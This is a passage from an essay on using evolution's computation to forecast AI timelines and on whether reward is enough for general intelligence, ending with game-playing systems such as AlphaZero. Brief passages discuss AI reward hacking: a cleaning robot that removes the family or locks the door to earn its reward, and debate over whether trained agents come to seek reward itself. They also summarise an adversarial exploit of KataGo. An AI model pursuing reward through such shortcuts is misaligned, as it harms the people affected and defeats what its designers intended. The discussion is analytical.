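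I find Hanson's argument from the empty sky stronger than his argument from spacing, because spacing under the model should be quite irregular. We can't tell from either argument which step was hard. Life appeared within a few hundred million years of becoming possible. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) cites a calculation by David Spiegel and Edwin Turner showing that this single case is compatible with life being nearly certain or astronomically improbable, although people often take it as a sign that life starts easily.

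### Was there a hard step after the apes?

The timing of the hard steps matters a great deal for AI, because engineers don't have to repeat the origin of life, and the 10^41 FLOP figure counts computation only from the first neurons onward. Of the five popular candidates for hard steps, only the emergence of *Homo sapiens* clearly came after the first neurons.

Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps in all and the last happened in this period, the chance that another did too is about 0.5%. Some people conclude that no hard steps happened in this period, because our ancestors got from apes to humans quickly and hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart.

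That conclusion depends on when the waiting began. If only an ape could have taken the last step, the wait was short and the step probably wasn't hard. But if many earlier animals could have taken it and didn't, the wait may have been hundreds of millions of years. In that case, the speed of the final change is little evidence that the step was easy, just as a lottery draw takes a minute even if the winner has waited thirty years to win.

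Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, conjecture that symbolic language was a hard step in this period. They put only one other step, the genetic code, in the same class. In both cases, a code and something that can read it had to develop together. Genes are useless without the molecular machinery that translates them, but they also contain the instructions for that machinery. Similarly, a word is useless until somebody else understands it. The researchers support the conjecture with a mathematical model in which only a narrow range of paths leads through such a transition. If they are right, a rerun of evolution could get as far as apes and stay there. A program trained on human text would avoid the problem, because it starts with a language that people already share.

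### How large is the correction?

Ahuja and Schmidt describe Ege Erdil's attempt to quantify the selection effect. Erdil concluded that it should raise the estimate by at most about six orders of magnitude, from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP.

The argument combines two ideas. Hanson estimates that a "grabby" civilisation, which expands and visibly changes a large region of space, arises about once per 10^20 planets, after about six hard steps (plausibly 3 to 12). The AI researcher John Schulman pointed out that running one attempt for longer is much more useful than running many separate attempts and picking the best, because each new attempt has to start from nothing. A simulated planet doesn't have to become uninhabitable after a few billion years, so its run could continue past that point.

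When success is unlikely, the chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Turning a chance of one in 10^20 into a good chance takes roughly 10^(20/*n*) times as long.

| Equally hard steps | How much longer the run must be | Total, starting from 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 |
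| 3 | 5 million times | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,200 times | 2 × 10^44 |
| 12 | 46 times | 5 × 10^42 |

With three steps, the result is slightly above Erdil's limit, and with six it is well below. But the table assumes that the steps are equally hard, and we can't tell from the dates whether they were. Suppose that five of the six steps each had a one in ten chance of happening in time, and the sixth had a chance of one in 10^15. The overall chance is still one in 10^20, but the run now has to be 10^15 times as long, because the sixth step takes nearly all of that time. So six orders of magnitude isn't a safe upper limit.

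The correction could also be much smaller, because Hanson's 10^20 covers everything from a bare planet to a civilisation spreading through space, and most of the difficulty may lie before the first neurons or after the first computers. Erdil also gave an argument for no correction at all, on the grounds that the abilities behind general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, while the last hard step was probably about 300 million years ago. That argument assumes that the wait for those abilities began with the apes. Ahuja and Schmidt leave both possibilities open and stress that the numbers depend heavily on Hanson's model.

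If Mills and colleagues are right, little or no correction is needed, because a lack of oxygen caused most of the delay in evolution, and a simulation can start with plenty. If there was a very hard step after the first neurons, the correction could be enormous for anyone who reruns evolution blindly. Engineers might be able to build that step in if they knew what it was, but nobody has shown that there was one.

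## What have AI forecasters made of these figures?

Cotra's report turned these figures into dates by comparing the computation needed to train transformative AI with the computation a developer could afford in each future year. The forecast is the first year in which a developer could afford enough. When Cotra shared the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux", and forecasters have argued about them ever since.

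### From anchors to dates

Cotra gave each of her six estimates a weight, roughly the probability that it is the right one to use. A 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI lists the medians and weights.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
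| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems so far | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% is for the possibility that all six estimates are far too low.

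The three horizon anchors start from the brain's speed. They assume that a transformative model performs about as much computation per second of experience as a brain, and has as many parameters as networks of that speed usually have. A network with more parameters needs more examples to learn from, so the total is

$$\text{FLOP per second of experience} \times \text{seconds per example} \times \text{number of examples}.$$

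The middle factor, the horizon, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has improved the model. For a model that predicts the next word, that is a second or less. If it is a year for a model that runs a company, each example takes 30 million times as much computation. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in her report.

If each anchor were a single number, the median of the mixture would be the medium-horizon figure, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, with 30% of the weight below it and 40% above. Evolution's 10% is all above the median, so the median would be the same whether Cotra put evolution at 10^38 or 10^60 FLOP. The evolution figure instead serves as a soft upper bound, a reason to doubt that AI needs much more than 10^41 FLOP. The bound is soft because rerunning evolution could take more computation than the original did.

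To estimate when developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. She arrived at an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

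### How long until 10^41?

Forecasters account for both hardware and algorithms with a measure called effective compute, which is the computation a training run performs multiplied by how much more efficient algorithms have become since some starting year. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 counts as about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, because getting the same result with 2020 methods would have taken that much computation.

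Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, so reaching 10^41 FLOP requires 10^18 times as much. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, that takes 18/log₁₀ *g* years, or 32 years if *g* is 3.6 and 17 years if *g* is 10.7.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* that Cotra and a later forecaster expected growth of 3.6 times a year, but that actual growth was 10.7 times a year. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply even slower growth of about 2.5 times a year (1.32 from prices × 1.41 from spending × 1.32 from algorithms).

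| Growth per year | Lifetime anchor, 10^28 | Medium horizon, 3 × 10^34 | Evolution anchor, 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2033 | 2049 | 2066 |
| 3.6 times | 2029 | 2041 | 2052 |
| 10.7 times | 2025 | 2031 | 2037 |

The medium-horizon date is close to Cotra's median of 2050 under the slowest growth. Under the fastest, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025. AI wasn't transformative by then, so either that anchor is too low or effective compute overstates progress.

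The dates for evolution are the least reliable because they require the trend to continue for the longest time. Reaching 10^41 in 2037 would require algorithms about 200 million times as efficient as those of 2020 and a training run of about 5 × 10^32 FLOP, five million times as large as a run of 10^26. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, expects growth to slow well before that, because by about 2030 the AI industry will be using a huge fraction of the world's new chips and memory and can no longer grow quickly by taking them from phones and games.

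Better algorithms probably don't bring anyone closer to performing 10^41 FLOP either. The gains since 2020 came from training networks by gradient descent, largely on human text, and they don't reduce the computation needed to simulate 10^21 worms. Performing evolution's computation in full would still require enough hardware. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs at most about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in about 18,000 years.

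The choice of starting year is another problem, according to a comment by David Schneider-Joseph quoted in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra estimated that the AI of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they can't show that 2020 is the right year to count from. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they improve by a factor of 3.5 billion in 20 years. The estimate of evolution's computation has no starting year either, because animals' nervous systems don't use the algorithms of any particular decade.

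### Must machines use computation as biology did?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejects the use of such figures to forecast AI. The essay is an imaginary argument with several generations of forecasters, including Moravec. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the human brain performs 10^13 operations per second, and he expected human-level AI when supercomputers reached that speed, in about 2010. Supercomputers did reach it by then, but nobody knew how to produce human-level AI with them.

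Yudkowsky argues that the date of AI's arrival depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have good graphs only for the first. The total computation evolution used can't replace the other two, because it shows only how much a search needed without any knowledge of how to build minds. Yudkowsky compares this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, since chips and brains use energy so differently. They also use computation very differently, and Yudkowsky thinks comparing them by computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how their use of it differs.

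The analogy is imperfect because someone with enough computation could in principle rerun evolution, but no one knows how to build a mind that runs on 20 watts. So the evolution figure might be an upper bound on the computation AI needs, even if it is useless as a prediction.

Holden Karnofsky defended the report this way in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he co-founded, had commissioned the report. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. He thought developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, and that they might lack suitable training tasks even if they had enough computation. He also disagreed with a reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* who had praised the framework as the equivalent of a climate model. Karnofsky said climate models try to include every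 major factor, while this framework left out factors that were almost certain to matter.

According to the report, by 2100 developers could afford to run as many computations as all animals in history had performed, and they would also have had 80 years to find better methods. Karnofsky would therefore be surprised if nobody had built transformative AI by then. He estimated the chance that someone would build it as at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

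But hardware alone can't supply that much computation within the report's own limits. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars to train. If each dollar bought a million times as much computation, a trillion-dollar run would still perform only about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The remaining factor of about three million would have to come from better algorithms. So the bound holds within this century only if engineers find a search that needs much less computation than evolution's. We can't infer that they will from the count of evolution's computation.

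Yudkowsky had responded to a similar defence of Cotra's estimates for training one huge network. His imaginary opponent objects that an estimate known to be too high is an upper bound, so it can't also be uninformative. Yudkowsky admits there is "some justice" in this and separates the two complaints. He thinks the method provides very little information about dates, and he has other reasons to think the dates are too late.

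He also offers a better way to use biology, for people who insist on using it. They can treat evolution's computation, which he puts at 10^43 operations, as the amount that someone who knows nothing about designing minds would need to produce intelligence. As knowledge grows, the amount needed falls towards the computation of a single brain. He reckoned that gradient descent had already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude. On this view, evolution's figure was most relevant in about 1960 and becomes less relevant with every discovery.

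Other critics objected to particular parts of the model. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* was of the model's "ecumenical" approach. According to Alexander, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data. Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain trends.

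### The error in algorithmic progress

Events have supported Hobbhahn on algorithms. Alexander finds in his retrospective that Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation fairly well. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. She also made the smaller mistake of leaving out the increasing length of training runs.

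Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six models, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each matched AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. The newest model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers could improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score.

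More than two-thirds of the error was already in the 68% figure. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and fast at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other major one, and the blogger nostalgebraist complained at the time that it rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

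In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median date for transformative AI from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's measurements into Davidson's version and got a median of 2030. Alexander takes this as a success for the framework, since 2030 is close to what many forecasters now expect, but nobody can yet check any of these forecasts against the actual date.

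The retrospective gives 10^45 FLOP for the evolution anchor, but Cotra's report gives 10^41. It also endorses treating every animal except nematodes as negligible, although insects probably performed more computation than nematodes did. Neither error affects its conclusions. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, the extra four orders of magnitude would delay the evolution anchor's date by only about four years and wouldn't change the median. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's results.

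His argument for that horizon is weaker. He rules out a horizon of seconds because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and it isn't yet transformative. But Cotra's horizon is the time a learner waits for feedback during training, which can be much shorter than the tasks it later performs. Language models begin their training by predicting one token at a time, and by 2026 they could often complete programming tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. This suggests that long tasks don't always require long horizons.

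Yudkowsky's record is mixed too. He suspected that scaled-up GPT models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, but they kept improving, with changes to their design and training. He also expected researchers to find faster routes than the one Cotra modelled, and the size of her error on algorithmic progress supports that view.

### Forecasts in 2026

Most forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can do. Wiblin's review in July 2026 covers AI companies' revenue, scores on many benchmarks, and the length of the programming tasks that models can complete, which had recently doubled about every four months. It also considers whether AI is speeding up research at the companies that build it, and how badly AI still runs shops and cafés. Wiblin's argument uses no biological anchors. Wiblin thinks fully automated AI research is plausible in 2028 but could take until the mid-2030s.

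Some forecasting models still measure progress in effective compute, but they set the requirement differently, by estimating when AI will speed up programmers enough, complete long enough tasks or earn enough revenue. Forecasters can check these trends every few months, which they can't do with an estimate of how many worms lived in the distant past. However, success at programming may not carry over to messier work.

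In 2020, the anchors also gave people a reason to think that transformative AI was not close, since the largest training runs used far less computation than most of the anchors. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report, no longer sees strong quantitative evidence that it is not close. Wiblin quotes him writing in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years are consistent with existing trends.

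The evolution figure therefore has almost no effect on current forecasts. It would matter again if today's methods stopped improving and researchers had no better option than a broad search for new ones. Even then, forecasters couldn't use it alone to predict a date, because the size of the search would depend on how much of evolution's computation researchers could avoid.

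## Is reward enough to produce general intelligence?

All the estimates of computation assume that a process guided by a score can produce general intelligence. Four reinforcement learning researchers at DeepMind argued for a bold version of this idea in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ..." by an agent in its environment. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, such as a brain or a program, and its body counts as part of the environment.

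### The squirrel and the pebbles

The paper's main example is a squirrel whose reward is freedom from hunger. To maximise this reward, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels so they don't steal its store. It gets no separate reward for remembering or bluffing, but it needs both because the world is complicated and nuts are hard to keep.

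The general argument has four steps:

1. In a rich world, getting the most reward takes many different abilities.
2. So anything that maximises reward in such a world must have those abilities.
3. A learner that keeps improving its reward by trial and error will acquire any ability that its world repeatedly demands.
4. So a good enough learner in a rich enough world will become generally intelligent.

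Silver and colleagues call the first half a hypothesis and the second half a conjecture. They do not guarantee how much experience a learner would need, and they admit that someone could construct worlds in which learning fails.

"Reward is Enough" also suggests that the choice of reward hardly matters for producing general intelligence. An agent that earned one point for every round pebble it collected might start by picking pebbles up. To get more, it might learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone, and eventually found a pebble-collecting company.

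They regard reproductive success as the reward that produced the brain a baby is born with. Trial and error, guided by rewards the brain generates itself, then helps turn it into an adult's brain. They allow that learners can start with some knowledge. For example, a newborn gazelle has to be ready to run from a lion, and evolution supplies that knowledge, as a designer would for a machine.

The agent can also learn from information other than reward. Silver and colleagues expect a good agent to predict what it will observe and to learn by watching others, as long as this helps it get reward later. So rats that learn a maze without food are not a counterexample. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend than its title suggests, but it also means that "enough" describes only the agent's goal, not all the information it learns from.

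The argument is weakest between its second and third steps. The second step concerns the most reward anyone could get, but a real learner gets only part of the way there. It may never develop an ability, even if having that ability would bring a huge reward. For example, a squirrel with the greatest possible supply of nuts would have orchards and harvesting machines, but squirrels have gone on burying nuts for tens of millions of years because a partial idea for a harvesting machine provides no food.

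### Does the claim say anything?

Herbert Roitblat argued in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the hypothesis is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence by the pursuit of reward. Roitblat compared this to the doctor in Molière's play who says opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

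The worry is reasonable because any behaviour maximises some reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs such a reward by giving +1 whenever the agent does what you want and −1 whenever it doesn't. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, shows how this can let a theory survive contrary evidence. The typical innovator can expect little or no profit, so the theory that innovators maximise money looks false. Its defenders can add "personal fulfilment" to the reward, but then nobody can say in advance what innovators are maximising.

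Silver and colleagues anticipated this. They agree that a reward designed for the purpose can produce any behaviour, but they make a stronger claim, that a learner pursuing a simple reward chosen for some other reason will develop many abilities. Someone could test this by fixing the pebble reward beforehand, putting a learner in a rich world, and seeing whether it ever learns to talk.

The hypothesis explains much less about animals that already exist, since a clever person can usually think of a reward that an ability might have served. Some abilities may have served none. Roitblat recalls an example from Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The triangular spaces in St Mark's in Venice are left over where arches meet, although their rich decoration makes them look as if the architect planned them for it. Mathematical ability may be a similar by-product. Selection for reproductive success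 built the brain that has it, but proving theorems probably didn't help our distant ancestors have more children.

Another problem is that an agent may find an easy shortcut to its reward. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot, rewarded for cleanliness, that must learn language to predict messes and social skills to make children tidier. Glukhov replies that the robot could instead get rid of the utensils, the pets and the whole family. A robot that could do this would have to be fairly intelligent, so the example is better evidence that simple goals are dangerous than that they fail to produce intelligence.

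A more mundane shortcut is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. A robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen clean could lock the door and succeed without ever needing to talk to people. An agent has to learn an ability only if nothing easier earns the reward. In nature, competitors remove many of the easy options. For example, a squirrel that buries all its nuts in one obvious place will soon lose them.

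Roitblat also objects that reward can only select among behaviours that something else has produced. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly like a bat. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, started with the rules, a way of representing the board and a method for searching through moves. The usual answer is that simple actions can combine into complicated ones, so a robot that can move its joints doesn't need a ready-made action called "wash a plate". That is true, but the robot still needs a network capable of learning the combination. The slides for a McGill University lecture, also called *Reward is Enough*, include a more modest alternative title, "Interaction + Goals are enough".

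### Can one number describe a goal?

Reward is a single number, but animals want many things. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that adding up these wants with fixed weights can miss the best choice.

Suppose an animal can spend the day in an open field, with 10 units of food and no safety, or in its burrow, with 10 units of safety and no food. At the edge of the wood it would get 4 of each. It needs some of both, so the edge is best. But if its reward is a weighted sum, with weight *w* on food and 1 − *w* on safety, the field scores 10*w*, the burrow scores 10(1 − *w*), and the edge scores 4. Whatever *w* is, either the field or the burrow scores at least 5, so the edge never gets the highest score.

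The problem here comes from adding the two amounts, not from using a single number. If the reward is the smaller of the two amounts, the edge scores 4 and the other places score 0. Vamplew and colleagues raise the harder case of strict priorities, such as never accepting any extra risk for any amount of food. No finite weight on safety can express this priority if the risks can be arbitrarily small.

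They also argue that the brain has no single reward because the value of food relative to water changes with hunger and thirst. I don't find this convincing, because a single reward function can depend on the state of the body and give more for water when the animal is thirsty. But separate rewards do have a practical advantage, because they let a learner adapt at once when its needs change. The salt-starved rats that rushed to a lever they used to avoid must have remembered that it meant salt, not just that it was bad.

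Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution has a single objective, reproductive fitness, and that it built animals with several internal objectives. Their argument therefore concerns learning within a lifetime, and leaves open whether a single objective was enough to produce the animals that do the learning.

### Goals that no reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that some goals can't be turned into Markov rewards, even in a tiny world. Markov rewards depend only on the current situation and action, and most reinforcement learning uses them.

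Markovian rewards can't express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why. Suppose always going north and always going east are both best policies from every starting square. Then north and east are both best moves in every square. An agent that zigzags between them makes only best moves, so zigzagging is also a best policy, even though it breaks the rule.

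Such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small worlds, typically with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They also found an efficient method that either constructs a reward for a task or establishes that none exists. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out any set of policies that involve no randomness.

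Giving the agent a little memory also solves the grid problem. If the agent's situation includes its last move, a designer can reward it for repeating that move.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a goal can become a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does. Some of these preferences are between gambles, because the agent can't be sure what will happen. Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice:

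- **Completeness:** for any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
- **Independence:** if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if B is between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these conditions give each history *h* a utility *u*(*h*), a number that says how good it is. To split that number into rewards for single steps, you need a fifth condition. Putting the same step *t* in front of two histories A and B may shrink the difference between them by some factor γ(*t*), from 0 to 1, but may not reverse it:

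$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal meets all five conditions exactly when there is a reward *r* for each step such that

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This is the discounted return from the maze example, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

The grid task fails the fifth condition. Suppose A continues north and B continues east. A is better after a first step north, and B is better after a first step east. Under the fifth condition, the difference between A and B in each case would have to be *u*(A) − *u*(B) multiplied by a non-negative number, so the two differences couldn't have opposite signs.

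Some sensible goals fail the other conditions. Suppose a factory wants to produce as much as possible while averaging at most 5 tonnes of pollution a day. Running fast makes 20 units and 10 tonnes of pollution a day, while running slowly makes 10 units and no pollution. The factory must prefer running slowly, because running fast exceeds the limit. But suppose it tosses a coin each day and stays idle on heads. Running fast on tails then averages 10 units and 5 tonnes a day, which is within the limit and beats the 5 units from running slowly. The preference has reversed, which violates independence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that writing a goal as a reward rules out values that can't be compared with one another.

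These results are about the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's older idea that all goals can be expressed as rewards. Reward could be enough for intelligence even if this hypothesis is false, because only some reward has to lead to intelligence. For example, a learner might learn to walk in a straight line because it helps with finding food, even though no simple reward describes that behavior. The results matter more to someone who has to specify a machine's goals.

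### Enough, given how much time?

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the best policy in a finite world if they try every action in every situation often enough, but this can take longer than the age of the universe. Suppose a task needs 100 correct choices between two options, and the only reward comes after all 100. A learner that guesses needs about 10^30 attempts on average, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion attempts a second. If it gets a reward after each correct choice, it needs at most 200 guesses.

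The pebble collector would get its first pebbles quickly, and small improvements in picking them up would immediately bring in more. But to go on to found a company, it would have to do things, such as learning to read, that bring in no extra pebbles for years. Silver and colleagues reply that a learner can fill in such gaps by making predictions and treating promising situations as progress. This helps, as in temporal-difference learning, but a learner has to reach the reward, or something already linked to it, before it can learn which situations are promising.

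The claim that reward is enough to produce general intelligence given unlimited time is weak, because random typing would also eventually produce a program for general intelligence, if one exists and someone can recognise it. To use "reward is enough" as advice to engineers, one needs the stronger claim that agents learn fast enough in environments engineers can provide. Silver and colleagues left that claim as a conjecture.

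### Selected by reward, or seeking it?

Even if reward can produce an intelligent mind, that mind needn't want reward, as AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in his influential essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Someone who would choose the pleasure of pizza over the pizza fits this definition.

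Turner describes a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever went on inside the robot just before, such as noticing rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about reward at the time, the reward doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward. The robot may come to care about tidying and refuse to press its own reward button, because pressing the button would turn it into a robot that no longer tidies.

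Evolution is the best-known example. It selected our ancestors for fitness, yet people use contraception, and few men try to father hundreds of children through sperm banks. In the past, liking sex and caring for children spread genes well enough that selection didn't have to produce minds that thought about genes. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, which scores what an agent does, from a target state, which the agent tries to bring about. Fitness was the success metric in human evolution, but almost nobody has it as a target state.

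Turner's argument doesn't rule out reward becoming a target. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern Branwen that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero, for example, looks ahead for moves that lead to a win, which is what it is rewarded for. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to simpler methods that strengthen successful actions without planning ahead. In 2025, he conceded that a model that read about rewards during pretraining could have thoughts about reward early on, and that training might strengthen them.

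Selection can produce minds that don't pursue what they were selected for, so reward could still be enough even though people ignore their reproductive fitness. But people with access to contraception and sperm banks are plainly not maximising fitness, so the argument that a maximiser must be intelligent doesn't explain why people are intelligent. The explanation has to be that selection kept whatever did slightly better than its rivals, and that in our lineage this happened to include better brains.

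### Experience and imitation

By 2025, language models had learned a great deal from human text without pursuing any reward in the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) acknowledge how general these models have become, but predict that the next generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. Their reason, quoted in TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, is that what models can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science "is rapidly approaching a limit". According to *Reading Notes of Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they also want rewards to come from what happens in the environment rather than from judgements people make beforehand.

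The 2021 paper argued that reward can give rise to every ability, while the 2025 essay is more about where a learner's information comes from. Someone could agree that human text will run out and still think a learner should start with it.

Sutton goes further and doubts that imitation is basic to intelligence. He debated this with Patel in September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*. According to a summary of the conversation, *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he argued that imitation comes second to trial and error and to learning to predict, and that understanding a squirrel's intelligence would take us "almost all the way" to understanding a human's.

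Sutton gave his reasons more fully in a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He says no animal learns by supervised learning, because nobody can show it how to move its muscles. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but the child has to discover which movements of its own mouth produce the word. His former student Khurram Javed adds that if he copied Sutton's exact mouth movements, he would make the wrong sound, because their mouths are different.

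The zebra finch fits this account, except that it also needs another bird's song to compare with its own as it practises. Sutton's argument shows that people can't learn muscle movements by being given the right answers, but not that the same is true of vocabulary or geometry, where much of the difficulty is in knowing what to say.

When the interviewers objected that squirrels can't prove theorems, Sutton said people differ from other animals only in degree, though he agreed that language and culture give us big advantages. He also said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and called language models an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint is that their weights stop changing once people start using them. This position is much milder than the claim that a machine should learn everything from reward.

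Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that imitation and reinforcement learning work well together, and described imitation as reinforcement learning in which "the episode is a token long". This is right in one sense, because a model could treat each token as an action and get a reward for matching the text. But with 100,000 possible tokens, seeing the right one teaches the model far more than a reward for guessing would.

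### Which version would evolution and the brain support?

If evolution counts as a reward learner, it supports the claim that selection by a single score can eventually build a generally intelligent learner. This required a vast population that kept producing variations, a world in which many small improvements raised that score, and perhaps 10^41 FLOP or more. The resulting brain has many signals of its own, including several kinds of reward and constant predictions. Yet no human brain has ever worked out language and mathematics by itself.

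Evolution doesn't support the idea that almost any reward in a rich environment is enough to produce general intelligence. It has only ever used one reward, and most of the organisms it has shaped, such as bacteria, have no brain. A defender can reply that bacteria never needed a brain, given their surroundings and tiny bodies. But then a "rich" environment has to mean one in which the particular agent does better by becoming intelligent, and part of Roitblat's circularity objection applies again.

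Evidence from the brain supports something close to the qualified claim in *Reward is enough*, and to what Sutton said in 2026. A learner that inherits a good structure and good reward functions can become generally intelligent by acting, predicting and learning from others, while reward helps determine how it uses what it learns. Neither evolution nor the brain has produced general intelligence from a single learner that started with random connections and one simple reward. An engineer who wants to do that can't cite nature as proof that it works, and would need evidence from machines.

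## What has reward-based training achieved in machines?

Engineers have used reward to train many impressive systems. Some started with random connections and the rules of a game, while others had already learned from trillions of words of human text. The less a system started with, the more of its success we can credit to reward.

### Learning games from scratch

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, starts with very little knowledge of the game, and its only reward is the game's result. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations and usually finds better moves than the network's first guesses. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choice of moves and to predict who actually won, which improves later searches.

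In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using about 5,000 specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. The same method worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero did about as well, even though its search did not use a built-in copy of the rules.

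Human examples turned out to be unnecessary for Go, but most of the improvement that came with dropping them was due to other changes. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, credit dropping human examples with raising the program's rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But DeepMind's AlphaGo Master, which used the newer network and learning method and still started from human games, was rated 4,858, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

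Even in Go, these programs have surprising weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program that learns much as AlphaZero does. Their program won over 97% of its games by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. An amateur player learned this strategy and won 14 of 15 games. Such positions were probably very rare in the games KataGo played against itself. AlphaZero's networks also couldn't generalise to a different game, since DeepMind trained a separate one for each game.

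Board games also suit this method unusually well, because a beginner playing another beginner wins about half the time and so always has something to learn from. StarCraft is harder, because a program that presses buttons at random almost never does anything useful. DeepMind therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games, and a test version without human data was far weaker.

### Many games and longer tasks

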